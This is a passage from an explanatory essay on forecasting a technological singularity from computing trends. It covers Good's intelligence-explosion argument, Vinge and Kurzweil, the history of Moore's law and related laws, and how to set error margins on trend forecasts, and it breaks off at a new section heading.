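# Planning for a technological singularity from the exponential laws of computing

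## What the singularity claim says and why planners look at computing trends

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines that improve machines advance technology too fast for people to predict or direct. The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity outgrows every finite limit. For example, the result of dividing 1 by a positive number grows without limit as that number shrinks towards zero. John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, applied the term to history in the 1950s, when he remarked to a colleague that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue.

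*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the habit of forecasting from growth curves to the historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams generalised the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Firms and governments that plan around artificial intelligence (AI) today start from a better curve, the improvement of computers, but they also infer that because a quantity has doubled steadily, it will keep doubling and something much bigger will follow.

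### Three versions of the claim

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, observed that discussions of the singularity had split into three schools. LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, associates the intelligence explosion school with I. J. Good, the event horizon school with Vernor Vinge, and the accelerating change school with Ray Kurzweil. Planners have to distinguish between these schools because they disagree about how useful trend lines are.

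Good, a British statistician, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could set a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. He gave the full argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

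This argument doesn't depend on a trend, so if it works, it works even if computers have stopped getting cheaper. Its weak point is the size of each step. A machine that improves its design by one per cent, then by half a per cent, then by a quarter, and so on, ends up only about two per cent better. Whether real improvements would shrink like this is a question about AI research that Good's definition cannot settle. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion*, a recent restatement of the argument, separates three feedback loops through which the steps could run: better software, better chip technology, and more chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it requires building factories.

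Good remarked in passing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted this forecast and added that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". Once something more intelligent than people drives progress, he argued, people can no more forecast the result than animals could have forecast human history. On his view, planners can use hardware trends to estimate roughly when the singularity will come, but not what will happen after it.

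Kurzweil, an inventor, bases his argument on the trend itself. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and set it out in steps in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001). People use the tools of one stage to build the tools of the next, so the pace rises. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself. Any particular method, such as shrinking the parts of a chip, eventually exhausts its potential, and then another method takes over. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) describes the outcome as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He states that growth rates stay finite throughout. He also thinks that people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, so he extends his curve past the point where Vinge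 thought prediction would fail.

Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. To get that figure, one has to credit each decade with the rate it reaches at its end: ten years at twice the starting rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, for a total of 20,460. A smooth doubling gives about 14,800. A larger problem is that nobody has a unit for a year of progress. Kurzweil's evidence is fifteen lists of milestones, from early life to modern technology, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. He argues that the pattern does not depend on who chose the events, but all the compilers were looking back from about the same date, and people tend to divide recent history more finely than remote history.

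Current usage is looser. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity", and described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. His description is close to Kurzweil's version but hard to reconcile with Vinge's.

### What computing offers a planner

Planners look to computing mainly because it offers a unit for measuring progress, which in general has none. Engineers can count the operations a computer performs, buyers know what they paid for it, and the records cover decades.

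A transistor is a tiny electrical switch. A chip is a small piece of silicon with many transistors, billions on a modern processor, connected in circuits that do arithmetic by opening and closing these switches. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular interval. Compute is the amount of calculation done or available. AI researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Price-performance is the amount of computing a fixed sum of money buys.

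A current AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, together with a recipe for combining them with an input. In training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the wanted one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. When someone later runs the model, the parameters stay fixed and the computer only calculates the output for a new input. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each fragment of text, and running it takes about two. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion fragments therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while producing one fragment of an answer takes about 2 × 10¹¹. Cheaper compute lowers both the cost of training, which the developer pays once per model, and the cost of running the model, which somebody pays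 every time it is used.

### Doubling times and the shapes of growth

A quantity that grows exponentially increases by a constant percentage each period, so it always takes the same time to double. Small differences in this doubling time lead to large differences in growth. Over ten years, a quantity grows 32-fold if it doubles every two years, about 100-fold if it doubles every eighteen months, and 1,024-fold if it doubles every year.

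Kurzweil illustrates how exponential growth surprises people with a lake whose owner goes on holiday while lily pads cover less than one per cent of the water. Seven doublings later, the pads cover the whole lake and the fish are dead. The pads must stop spreading once the lake is full, so their growth follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point, and levels off. In hyperbolic growth, by contrast, the percentage growth rate itself rises, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

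The table gives one example of each. The exponential quantity doubles every two years. The S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000, and its growth rate falls in proportion to the room left under the ceiling. In the hyperbolic case the first doubling takes two years and every later one takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, which is enough to fit infinitely many doublings into thirty years. (For year t the formula is 30/(30 − t), raised to the tenth power.)

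| Year | S-curve | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 7.9 | 8 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 31 | 32 | 58 |
| 20 | 506 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 28 | 943 | 16,384 | 577 billion |
| 30 | 970 | 32,768 | no finite value |

For the first four years the columns stay within five per cent of one another, and real data are often noisier than that. Early on, the S-curve is still far below its ceiling, and the shortening of the hyperbolic doublings has not yet added up to much. The S-curve is harder to distinguish from the exponential, staying within ten per cent of it for more than thirteen years. With a ceiling of a million instead of a thousand, it would stay that close for more than thirty-three years, so early data contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

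Forecasters usually plot such data on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, for example 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. An S-curve bends downwards from the line and a hyperbola bends upwards. An upward bend can also come from exponential growth in the growth rate, which is how Kurzweil interprets the bend he reports in his chart of computer speed per dollar. Such growth is very fast but still finite at every date. Logarithmic charts also make large errors look small, since a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two misses by less than a third of the step from 10 to 100.

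Only the hyperbolic column contains a singularity in the mathematical sense. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, an essay from a technology policy centre at Princeton, treats the whole theory as a claim about the future growth rate of machine intelligence. On that reading, most of the dispute is about which column applies. A small change in the assumed growth rate is enough to move from one column to another. In the table's hyperbolic case, the growth rate doubles only each time the quantity grows a thousandfold, yet the quantity still reaches infinity in a finite time. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found the same sensitivity across the models he reviewed, with even small increasing returns tending to produce radical growth.

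Growth that once seemed to be accelerating without limit has often slowed. *mathematical models of progress*, an online essay, notes that a hyperbola with a singularity year fits population data decently until 1960 but not afterward. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford student project, cites the physicist Theodore Modis for many cases in which growth that first looked exponential turned out to follow an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, but replies that a successor takes over from each one, so the S-curves combine into an overall exponential. His argument depends on successors that do not exist yet, so a planner has to judge it case by case. Growth that levels off can still bring dramatic change. In one model described in *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011), growth is an S-curve and the singularity is its inflection point, a historically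 brief passage from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one.

### Four claims behind a plan

Someone who commits money or passes a law because of a computing trend has to accept four claims:

1. The measured trend is real.
2. It will continue for as long as the plan needs it to.
3. It leads to transformative machine intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the economically important work that people do, including research.
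4. Acting now beats waiting.

Fisher and Severini report a shorter list from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named two conditions for a radical transformation of humanity: present trends continue, and superintelligence proves feasible. Bostrom thought both were likely but not certain. A planner needs more than these two conditions, because planning also relies on particular data and requires choosing when to act.

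Each claim can be false even if the others are true. An apparent trend can be an artefact of the unit or the machines chosen for the plot. A real trend can also end, and Vinge himself described how hardware curves could level off if designers fail to automate the growing complexity of chip design.

The step to machine intelligence can fail even if the hardware keeps improving. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while others suspected the gap might be as much as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in 20 years and the larger in 66. Even with hardware that matched the brain, people would still have to write the software, which Vinge expected to involve many false starts.

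Kurzweil illustrates the problem of when to act with the internet bubble of 1997–2000. By his account, internet adoption grew smoothly and exponentially through boom and bust, yet investors who were right about the growth still overpaid for the shares. He also thinks most inventions fail because of bad timing, and seldom because the engineers could not make them work. Falling prices are a reason to wait, since a buyer who holds off for one doubling time gets twice the computing for the same money. Vinge argues against waiting on the grounds that the competitive advantage of each advance is so large that whoever abstains merely lets someone else get there first. Fisher and Severini add that belief in a coming transformation itself creates this pressure, so the value of moving early depends partly on what rivals believe.

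The plan needs all four claims to hold, so moderate confidence in each means lower confidence in the whole. A planner who gives the first claim an 80 per cent chance, and each later one 80 per cent if those before it hold, should give all four together about 41 per cent. If one of the claims fails, transformative machine intelligence could still arrive. Good's argument did not use a trend, and software could advance while hardware stood still. But the planner could no longer use the trend as a reason to act or as a way to set the date.

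The chain also gives the planner an order of work. The planner first chooses a computing law, then makes a forecast from it with error margins, then considers whether the hardware will keep improving and what the trends in AI systems add. The planner can then ask how much machine intelligence more compute adds, and whether AI would speed up its own development. Decisions about investment, shared industry schedules and public policy depend on those answers, and so do the rules for changing course when the data stop fitting the forecast.

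## Which computing law to use and what it measures

People quote Moore's law in several versions. The quantity that doubles may be the number of components on a chip, the speed of a computer or the amount of computing a dollar buys, and the doubling time may be twelve, eighteen or twenty-four months. A planner therefore needs to know which quantity grew at which rate before extrapolating any of them.

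### Moore's forecast of 1965

In 1965 the trade magazine *Electronics* asked Gordon Moore, director of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to predict the next ten years of his industry. Many customers still preferred to buy separate transistors and wire them up themselves. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that components would be cheapest when many shared one piece of silicon.

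For simple circuits, Moore reasoned, the silicon and its package cost about the same however many components they hold, so doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But every added component is another possible defect, and one defect can ruin the chip. Beyond some size, the maker throws away so many chips that the cost per working component rises again. The cost curve is therefore U-shaped, and in 1965 its lowest point was at about 50 components per circuit.

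Moore gave no formula, but a simple one reproduces the shape. Suppose a chip with n components costs C to make and package, and a fatal defect turns up on average once in every d components. If defects fall at random, a fraction e^(−n/d) of the chips work, so each working component costs

(C/n) × e^(n/d)

which is lowest when n equals d. With C at one dollar and d at 50, a component costs 12 cents on a 10-component chip, 5.4 cents on a 50-component chip and 27 cents on a 200-component chip. If engineers then halve the defect rate, the cheapest chip has 100 components, at 2.7 cents each. Better manufacturing thus lowers the bottom of the U and also moves it towards bigger chips.

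Moore observed that the bottom of the curve had moved to twice as many components each year. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast, counts five data points behind this, from 1959 to 1964. The first was a single transistor, or one component. Doubling that every year gives 64 components in 1965 and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, in 1975, which Moore rounded to 65,000. He also calculated that this many components would fit in a quarter of a square inch at the dimensions already in use in 1965.

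The forecast was for the chip size with the lowest cost per component. Engineers could have built bigger chips, but each component would have cost more. In a later talk, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) explained that he had treated the cheapest chip per component and the most complex one as nearly the same, because costs climb so steeply past the minimum. He added that he hadn't expected much precision. The most complex device on his 1975 chart had about 32,000 components by his later count, half the number he had forecast, which put it one year behind after ten years of annual doubling.

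### The revision of 1975

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed the growth in components per chip since 1959 to three causes. The largest chips had about 20 times the area, and finer lines with narrower gaps between them fitted 32 times as many components into a given area. Together these explained a 640-fold increase, but sixteen annual doublings amounted to an increase of about 65,000-fold. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", such as designs that removed unused silicon between components.

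Moore saw no reason for chip area or line width to stop improving soon, but he expected clever design to add at most another factor of four, because designers were running out of unused space on the chip. The newest type of memory, the charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its data cells side by side with almost nothing between them. He expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

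Moore expected the slowdown only at the end of the decade because he knew about Intel's unreleased products. By his 1995 account, Intel was about to announce a CCD memory four times the size of the existing one and was working on another four times larger still. He expected these to keep the industry on annual doubling for a few more years. Then engineers traced random errors in memory chips to alpha particles, a form of radiation, coming from the packaging. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the new memories never reached the market, so the rate slowed at once. Five years of annual doubling multiply a quantity by 32, but five years at the slower rate multiply it by only 5.7. Although Moore had the new rate about right, the loss of one product line could still put a forecast for 1980 off by a factor of five or six.

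Moore's breakdown of the causes was a better guide to later growth than his knowledge of coming products. Area and line width had supplied about 9.3 of the sixteen doublings, or one every 21 months. Moore later said that actual chips had followed that rate more closely than the two-year doubling he announced.

### Where eighteen months came from

Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore’s Law* attributes the eighteen-month version to David House, an Intel executive, in about 1975, and adds that Moore never formally agreed to it. Moore told an interviewer in Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, "I never said 18 months." House was talking about performance, which doubled sooner than the component count because chips were gaining components and their clocks, which set how many steps a processor takes per second, were also getting faster.

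The eighteen-month figure was attributed to Moore anyway. Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, gave it as Moore's 1975 revision and wrote it as a formula for circuits per chip, although Moore's figure in the 1975 paper was two years. Eighteen months was accurate for the speed of personal computers. Our World in Data's *What is Moore’s Law?* puts the doubling time of their computing capacity at 1.5 years between 1975 and 2009.

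### How the definition moved

The choice of chips also changed, which makes the law's record look better than it was. Moore's 1975 chart has no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years near the limit of what was possible. Makers could at the time produce bigger chips than designers knew how to use. Moore had a reason to leave the smaller chips out, since he wanted to track the limit, but they would have fallen below his line. In 1977 Robert Noyce, his partner at Intel, reprinted the chart in two widely read magazines. Noyce's caption referred only to circuit complexity, without Moore's qualification that the chart covered "complex integrated circuits". His readers saw what looked like nearly twenty years of unbroken growth in circuits generally.

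By the early 1980s, people in the industry understood Moore's law as a rule about DRAM memory chips. A DRAM repeats one small cell many times, so it's easy to design and very dense. When processors became the industry's other main product, they fell below the memory curve because their circuits are more varied and less dense. People measured processors by transistor count or by speed and called both trends Moore's law, but speed can rise while the transistor count stays the same. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991, with no change in transistor count, which was Moore's original measure.

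DRAMs at least allow a consistent measurement. An exponential curve fitted to 43 of them, launched from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, gives 31 per cent growth a year in transistors per square millimetre and a doubling time of about 26 months. The fit accounts for 76 per cent of the variation between the points. The two rates appear to disagree, because a quantity that grows by 31 per cent, compounded annually, doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.31 = 2.57 years, or 31 months.

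The 31 per cent growth rate and the 26-month doubling time agree only if the rate is continuous, meaning that each moment's growth immediately starts to grow as well. The doubling time is then ln 2 / 0.31, or 2.24 years, which is just under 27 months. A continuous rate of 31 per cent equals growth of 36 per cent a year, because e^0.31 is 1.36. Someone who took the published figure for a yearly percentage would forecast 15-fold growth over ten years instead of the fitted curve's 22-fold. The fit also measures density, whereas Moore counted components per chip, and chips were getting larger too. A 26-month doubling time for density therefore doesn't show that the component count was falling behind Moore's two-year doubling.

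The trend is real despite the shifting definitions. Moore predicted in 1975 that components per chip would double every two years, and decades of later data can test that prediction. Laws (2017), in *Fairchild Semiconductor*, a museum history of the company, judged that chips with 30 billion transistors still complied with it. Growth from 32,000 components in 1975 to that number is 19.8 doublings in 42 years, or one every 25 months. The history does undermine the idea that a single law has passed every test since 1959. A planner can avoid shifting definitions by writing down the quantity to be measured, and the rule for which machines count, before fitting a curve.

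### The other laws

Even for one company's products over the same years, the measured growth depends heavily on which quantity is chosen. Fortune (2015) reported that Intel's then chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said Intel's chips had improved 3,500-fold in performance and 90,000-fold in energy efficiency since their introduction. Those gains are about 12 doublings in performance and 16 in energy efficiency.

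| Law or series | What it counts | Measured rate | Period | Position in 2025–26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dennard scaling | Power per unit of chip area as transistors shrink | Constant | 1974 to the early 2000s | Ended |
| Koomey's law | Calculations per unit of electricity | Doubling every 1.57 years | 1946–2009 | Slower since 2000, at 2.3 to 2.6 years; the same machine led the supercomputer efficiency ranking from November 2025 to November 2026 |
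| Kryder's law | Bits stored per square inch of hard disk | Doubling every 1.9 years | 1956–2005 | Much slower since about 2010 |
| Supercomputer speed (TOP500) | Operations per second of the fastest listed machine | Doubling every 15 months | 1993–2018 | Every 25 months from 2018 to 2026 |
| Kurzweil's series | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling every three years, then two, then one | 1910–1950, 1950–1966, about 2001 | AI chips have improved more slowly per dollar |
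| Nordhaus's series | Cost of a standard amount of computing | Slow until about 1940, then fast | Nineteenth century to the 2000s | Ends before the boom in AI chips |
| AI-chip price-performance | Operations per second per dollar | 30 per cent a year, doubling every 2.6 years | Up to about 2024 | Scarce components in 2026 work against buyers |

Dennard scaling explains why the other measures moved together for so long. Moore had already remarked in his 1965 article that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power per unit area, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM turned this into a method. The method reduces every dimension of a transistor and its voltage by the same factor. With a factor of 0.7, the energy of one switching operation falls to about a third, because it is proportional to the transistor's capacity to hold charge, which falls to 0.7, and to the square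 of the voltage, which falls to 0.49. The smaller transistor can switch 1.4 times as often, so its power falls to about half. Its area also halves, so power per unit area stays the same.

While this worked, each generation of chips had twice as many components and a faster clock, but produced no extra heat. Clock speeds rose from about 5 million cycles per second in 1981 to 2 billion in 2000. They levelled off soon afterwards at around 3.5 billion, once heat and leaking current prevented further increases. Component counts continued to double, but makers had to use the new components for more processors working side by side, which speeds up only work that software can split into parts.

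Gains in energy efficiency slowed at about the same time. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, had found one steady trend from the first electronic computers to 2009. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he recounts that when he looked at the later years separately, the doubling time after 2000 was 2.6 years, a change the long average had hidden. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024) studied supercomputers in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*. Their sample was 9,682 machines from the lists of 2008 to 2023, according to the AlphaGalileo press notice *UGR researchers conclude that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles*.

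Prieto and colleagues found that supercomputers' energy efficiency doubled every 2.29 years and their performance every 1.85. Over ten years at those rates, performance grows about 42-fold and efficiency about 21-fold, so part of the growth in speed comes from a doubling of power use.

Kryder's law, named after the disk engineer Mark Kryder, describes the growth in how many bits fit into a square inch of disk. Disk makers fitted about 2,000 in 1956 and about 100 billion in 2005. The law does not measure how fast a computer can retrieve those bits. Reading a disk means moving mechanical parts, and the Computer History Museum's *2015*, a later survey, notes that disk speed greatly lagged the other growth rates. A planner who needs to store training data could still use a storage trend, but it does not measure how much calculation a machine can do.

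The TOP500 has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993 using one standard problem, so its method is unusually consistent. The fastest machine's theoretical peak rose from 131 billion operations per second in June 1993 to 188 million billion in June 2018, doubling about every 15 months. In June 2026, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gave a peak of 2,736 million billion for a new Chinese machine. That is less than four doublings in the eight years since 2018, or one every 25 months.

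That slowdown is real for the machines on the list, but the list covers a shrinking share of the world's computing. The listed machines had a total performance of 14.99 exaflops in November 2025, according to the blog survey *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) (an exaflop here is a billion billion operations per second). A year later the total was 19.57 exaflops, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). It rose 31 per cent over the year but only 4.4 per cent in the second half. LineShine alone supplied 2.2 of the 4.6 exaflops added. Owners also choose whether to submit their machines, and China had entered none of its large new ones for years before LineShine.

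The November 2026 TOP500 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports the compilers' explanation that the buyers of AI data centres now take the chips. It also cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. The TOP500 total barely grew during this building boom, so it was a poor measure of the world's computing in 2026.

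The ranking also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Its standard problem uses 64-bit numbers, which are precise but slow to process, while AI models run well on much shorter ones. On a second test that allows shorter numbers, LineShine, the world's fastest computer by the main measure, comes fourth with 7.9 exaflops, while the American machine El Capitan reaches 16.7. The second test is closer to what a planner needs for work on AI.

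Kurzweil's chart goes back further than any other series used to argue for a singularity. It plots calculations per second per $1,000 for machines built throughout the twentieth century, using five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips. The trend continues through all five, which supports his claim that a new technology takes over when an old one runs out. His 2001 essay gives a doubling time of three years before 1950, two years from then until 1966, and one year after that.

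Kurzweil's chart has weaknesses as data. He picked well-known machines in hindsight, and early computers cost far more than $1,000, so nobody could have bought $1,000 worth of one. A calculation on a mechanical adder is also a different unit of work from one on a modern chip.

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus built a more careful series that starts with people calculating by hand. He found a major break in the trend around the Second World War, with much faster growth after it. A curve through the whole period bends upwards in either series, but a single break can produce that bend without continuing acceleration. Nordhaus estimated the total gain since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times. These estimates differ by more than five doublings, entirely because of how a unit of computing is defined.

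More recent data on AI chips do not continue Kurzweil's acceleration. Epoch AI found that leading AI chips became 30 per cent more cost-effective each year, doubling every 2.6 years, which is slower than Kurzweil's rate for the 1950s. The comparison is rough, because his machines were general-purpose computers and because shorter number formats have given AI chips a gain on top of the trend. Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* puts that gain at tenfold for the switch from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit circuits. Designers can shorten the numbers only a few more times before no precision is left.

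### Choosing a law for a data centre

Suppose a firm fills a new data centre with AI chips today and wants to predict how much computing the site will provide in five years. The law it should use depends on which resource limits the site's computing.

If the site has a fixed electricity supply, the firm needs operations per watt, which grow at 40 per cent a year according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). If the firm has a fixed budget, it needs operations per dollar, which grow at 30 per cent a year. If floor space is fixed, it needs operations per square metre, which are harder to estimate because they depend on how many chips the operator can pack into a rack and still cool. The speed of a single chip is a rough substitute, assuming the number of chips per square metre stays the same. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine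 learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts growth in that speed at 36 per cent a year for 16-bit arithmetic.

The table gives the site's computing after five years as a multiple of today's. The third column assumes the firm replaces every chip at the end of the fifth year. The last column assumes it replaces a fifth of them each year, so some of its chips are always old.

| The site is short of | Rate to use | All replaced in year five | A fifth replaced each year |
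| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 40% a year per watt | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Money | 30% a year per dollar | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Floor space | 36% a year per chip | 4.7 | 2.8 |

Using the wrong law here causes large errors. With Koomey's historical doubling time of 1.57 years, the forecast for the power-limited site would be 9.1 times its present computing instead of 5.4. With an eighteen-month doubling time, the forecast for the money-limited site would be a tenfold gain, nearly three times what the price trend supports. The replacement schedule matters about as much as the choice between the three rows, and a planner who looks only at the newest chips will overlook its effect.

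A firm that starts out short of power can become short of money during the five years. Efficiency has grown faster than price-performance, so buying enough new hardware to use the same amount of power costs about 45 per cent more in year five than at the start (5.4 divided by 3.7). If the budget hasn't grown, the firm runs out of money before it runs out of power, and should switch from the first row to the second. A site that starts out short of money stays short of it, and by year five uses only about 70 per cent of its original power. The 2026 shortage of memory and other components also makes money more likely to run out first, because it raises prices.

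The gap between 36 and 40 per cent is too small to base a decision on, because the two figures come from different sets of chips. The floor-space figure is the weakest of the three. Epoch AI also reports that raw operations per second have grown by only about 20 per cent a year. Specialised circuits and shorter number formats account for the rest. At 20 per cent, the multiple after five years is 2.5 instead of 4.7, so the firm should check whether its software can use the shorter formats.

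Memory speed, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast a chip can run a language model, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to produce each fragment of an answer. According to Epoch AI's trends page, the memory capacity and bandwidth of AI chips double only every four years, which is a factor of 2.4 in five. A firm that mostly answers users' requests may therefore get barely half the improvement per chip that it would expect from the arithmetic figure, unless it can use each fetch from memory for many requests.

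## How to forecast from a trend with error margins

The forecast for the money-limited data centre was a single number, 3.7 times today's computing after five years. Before the firm signs contracts based on it, it needs to know whether the real figure could plausibly be 2 or 7. Error margins are usually far too narrow when they are calculated the way many people would do it, by extending the best straight line through past data on a logarithmic chart and basing the margins on how far the points stray from that line.

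### Why a fitted line looks too certain

A simple regression on time fits a trend line to the data and treats each year's value as the trend plus a random shock that affects only that year. If chips improve unusually fast this year, the forecast for next year still returns to the old line. But many real shocks last, because engineers who find a better way to etch silicon keep using it in later years.

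Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore used a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of the quantity, so that a rise of 0.1 means growth of about 10 per cent and a rise of 0.69 means a doubling. If μ is the average yearly growth, the two models are:

- Regression: this year's y = starting value + μ × years elapsed + this year's shock
- Random walk: this year's y = last year's y + μ + this year's shock

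In the random walk, each year starts where the last one ended, so every shock stays in the series permanently. A forecast therefore starts from the latest figure instead of the trend line.

The mistake is easy to make because past data can look much the same under both models. Suppose a series is a random walk whose yearly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2. (About two-thirds of outcomes lie within one standard deviation of the average, and 95 per cent within about two.) Someone who fits a line to eleven yearly figures will typically find a scatter of only about 0.19 around it, because the line tilts to follow the accumulated shocks. The textbook regression formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.33 for a forecast ten years ahead, or a factor of 1.4 either way. The correct figure for the random walk is 0.89, or a factor of 2.4.

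### Where the error formula comes from

The random walk forecast for t years ahead is the latest value of y plus t times the average yearly change in y over the past m years. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by m, so an unusual first or last year can distort it.

New shocks will push the outcome away from the forecast. If one year's shock has a standard deviation of K, its variance is the square of that, K². The variances of independent shocks add up, so t years of shocks have a variance of K²t.

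The estimated slope is also slightly wrong, because past shocks affected the average. An average of m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m. Over t years, the error in the slope grows t-fold and its variance t²-fold, to K²t²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up to K²(t + t²/m). The standard deviation of the forecast error in y is the square root of that:

K × √(t + t²/m)

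With K = 0.2, ten years of data and a forecast ten years ahead, t and t²/m are both 10, so the standard deviation is 0.2 × √20 = 0.89. Since e^0.89 is 2.4, the outcome has about a two-in-three chance of lying within a factor of 2.4 of the forecast. The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of 5.8. A quantity that doubles every two years rises by 0.35 a year on the logarithmic scale, so an error of one standard deviation makes the forecast about 2.6 years early or late.

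A longer record reduces the error in the slope, but even an endless one would leave a margin of error of a factor of 1.9 from future shocks. With ten years of data and a forecast twenty years ahead, the factor rises to 4.7.

### Testing the formula on old data

Farmer and Lafond tested the method on the costs of 53 technologies, from milk and beer to transistors. They picked a past year, estimated the slope and K from the five yearly changes leading up to it, and forecast every later year in the series. They then moved forward one year at a time and repeated this, producing 8,212 forecasts to compare with actual costs. They divided each error by the estimated K of its series so they could pool results from steady and erratic technologies.

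The errors grew with the time horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks tended to come in runs, with one good year making another more likely. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding a fraction of each year's shock to the following year's change. A fraction of 0.63 reproduced the observed errors up to twenty years ahead. The average they measured in the individual series was only about 0.25, so the larger figure may also compensate for other faults in the model. The larger figure is still better for planning because it matches the errors forecasters would have made.

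The planner also has to estimate K, which widens the margins. With ten yearly changes, the 95 per cent range extends 2.26 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96, so the factor of 5.8 becomes 7.6. Correlated shocks raise the standard deviation in the example from 0.89 to about 1.19, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3, or about 3.4 years of growth. With both corrections, the 95 per cent factor is roughly 15, so a planner who expects 32-fold growth over ten years should allow for growth from about 2-fold to 470-fold.

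Longer records narrow this range. When Farmer and Lafond used more past data, up to sixteen yearly changes, the errors shrank about as much as the model predicts. The table applies their formula for correlated shocks to the full records of four of their series. The margins are one standard deviation for forecasts ten years ahead.

| Technology | Years of data | K | Expected fall in cost | Margin as a factor | Margin in years |
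| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors | 38 | 0.24 | 150-fold | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| DRAM memory | 37 | 0.38 | 90-fold | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Hard disks | 20 | 0.32 | 330-fold | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| Solar panels | 34 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Solar panels have the smallest error margin when it is expressed as a factor but the largest when it is expressed in years, because a slow trend takes a long time to make up for a bad shock. A planner with a fixed date needs the margin as a factor, while one waiting for a price to reach some threshold needs it in years.

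For the data centre, we assume a K of 0.2, a little below the transistor figure, and ten years of price data. With correlated shocks, the margin five years ahead is a factor of about 2. The forecast of 3.7 becomes a range from 1.8 to 7.5, and the result has about a one in three chance of falling outside that range.

The formula gives symmetrical errors on the logarithmic scale, but the actual errors were not quite symmetrical. In forecasts more than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this. The method has also been used for real forecasts. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) reports that renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95 per cent ranges. This is weak support, because the ranges are wide and Farmer helped to invent the method.

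### Forecasting by date or by production

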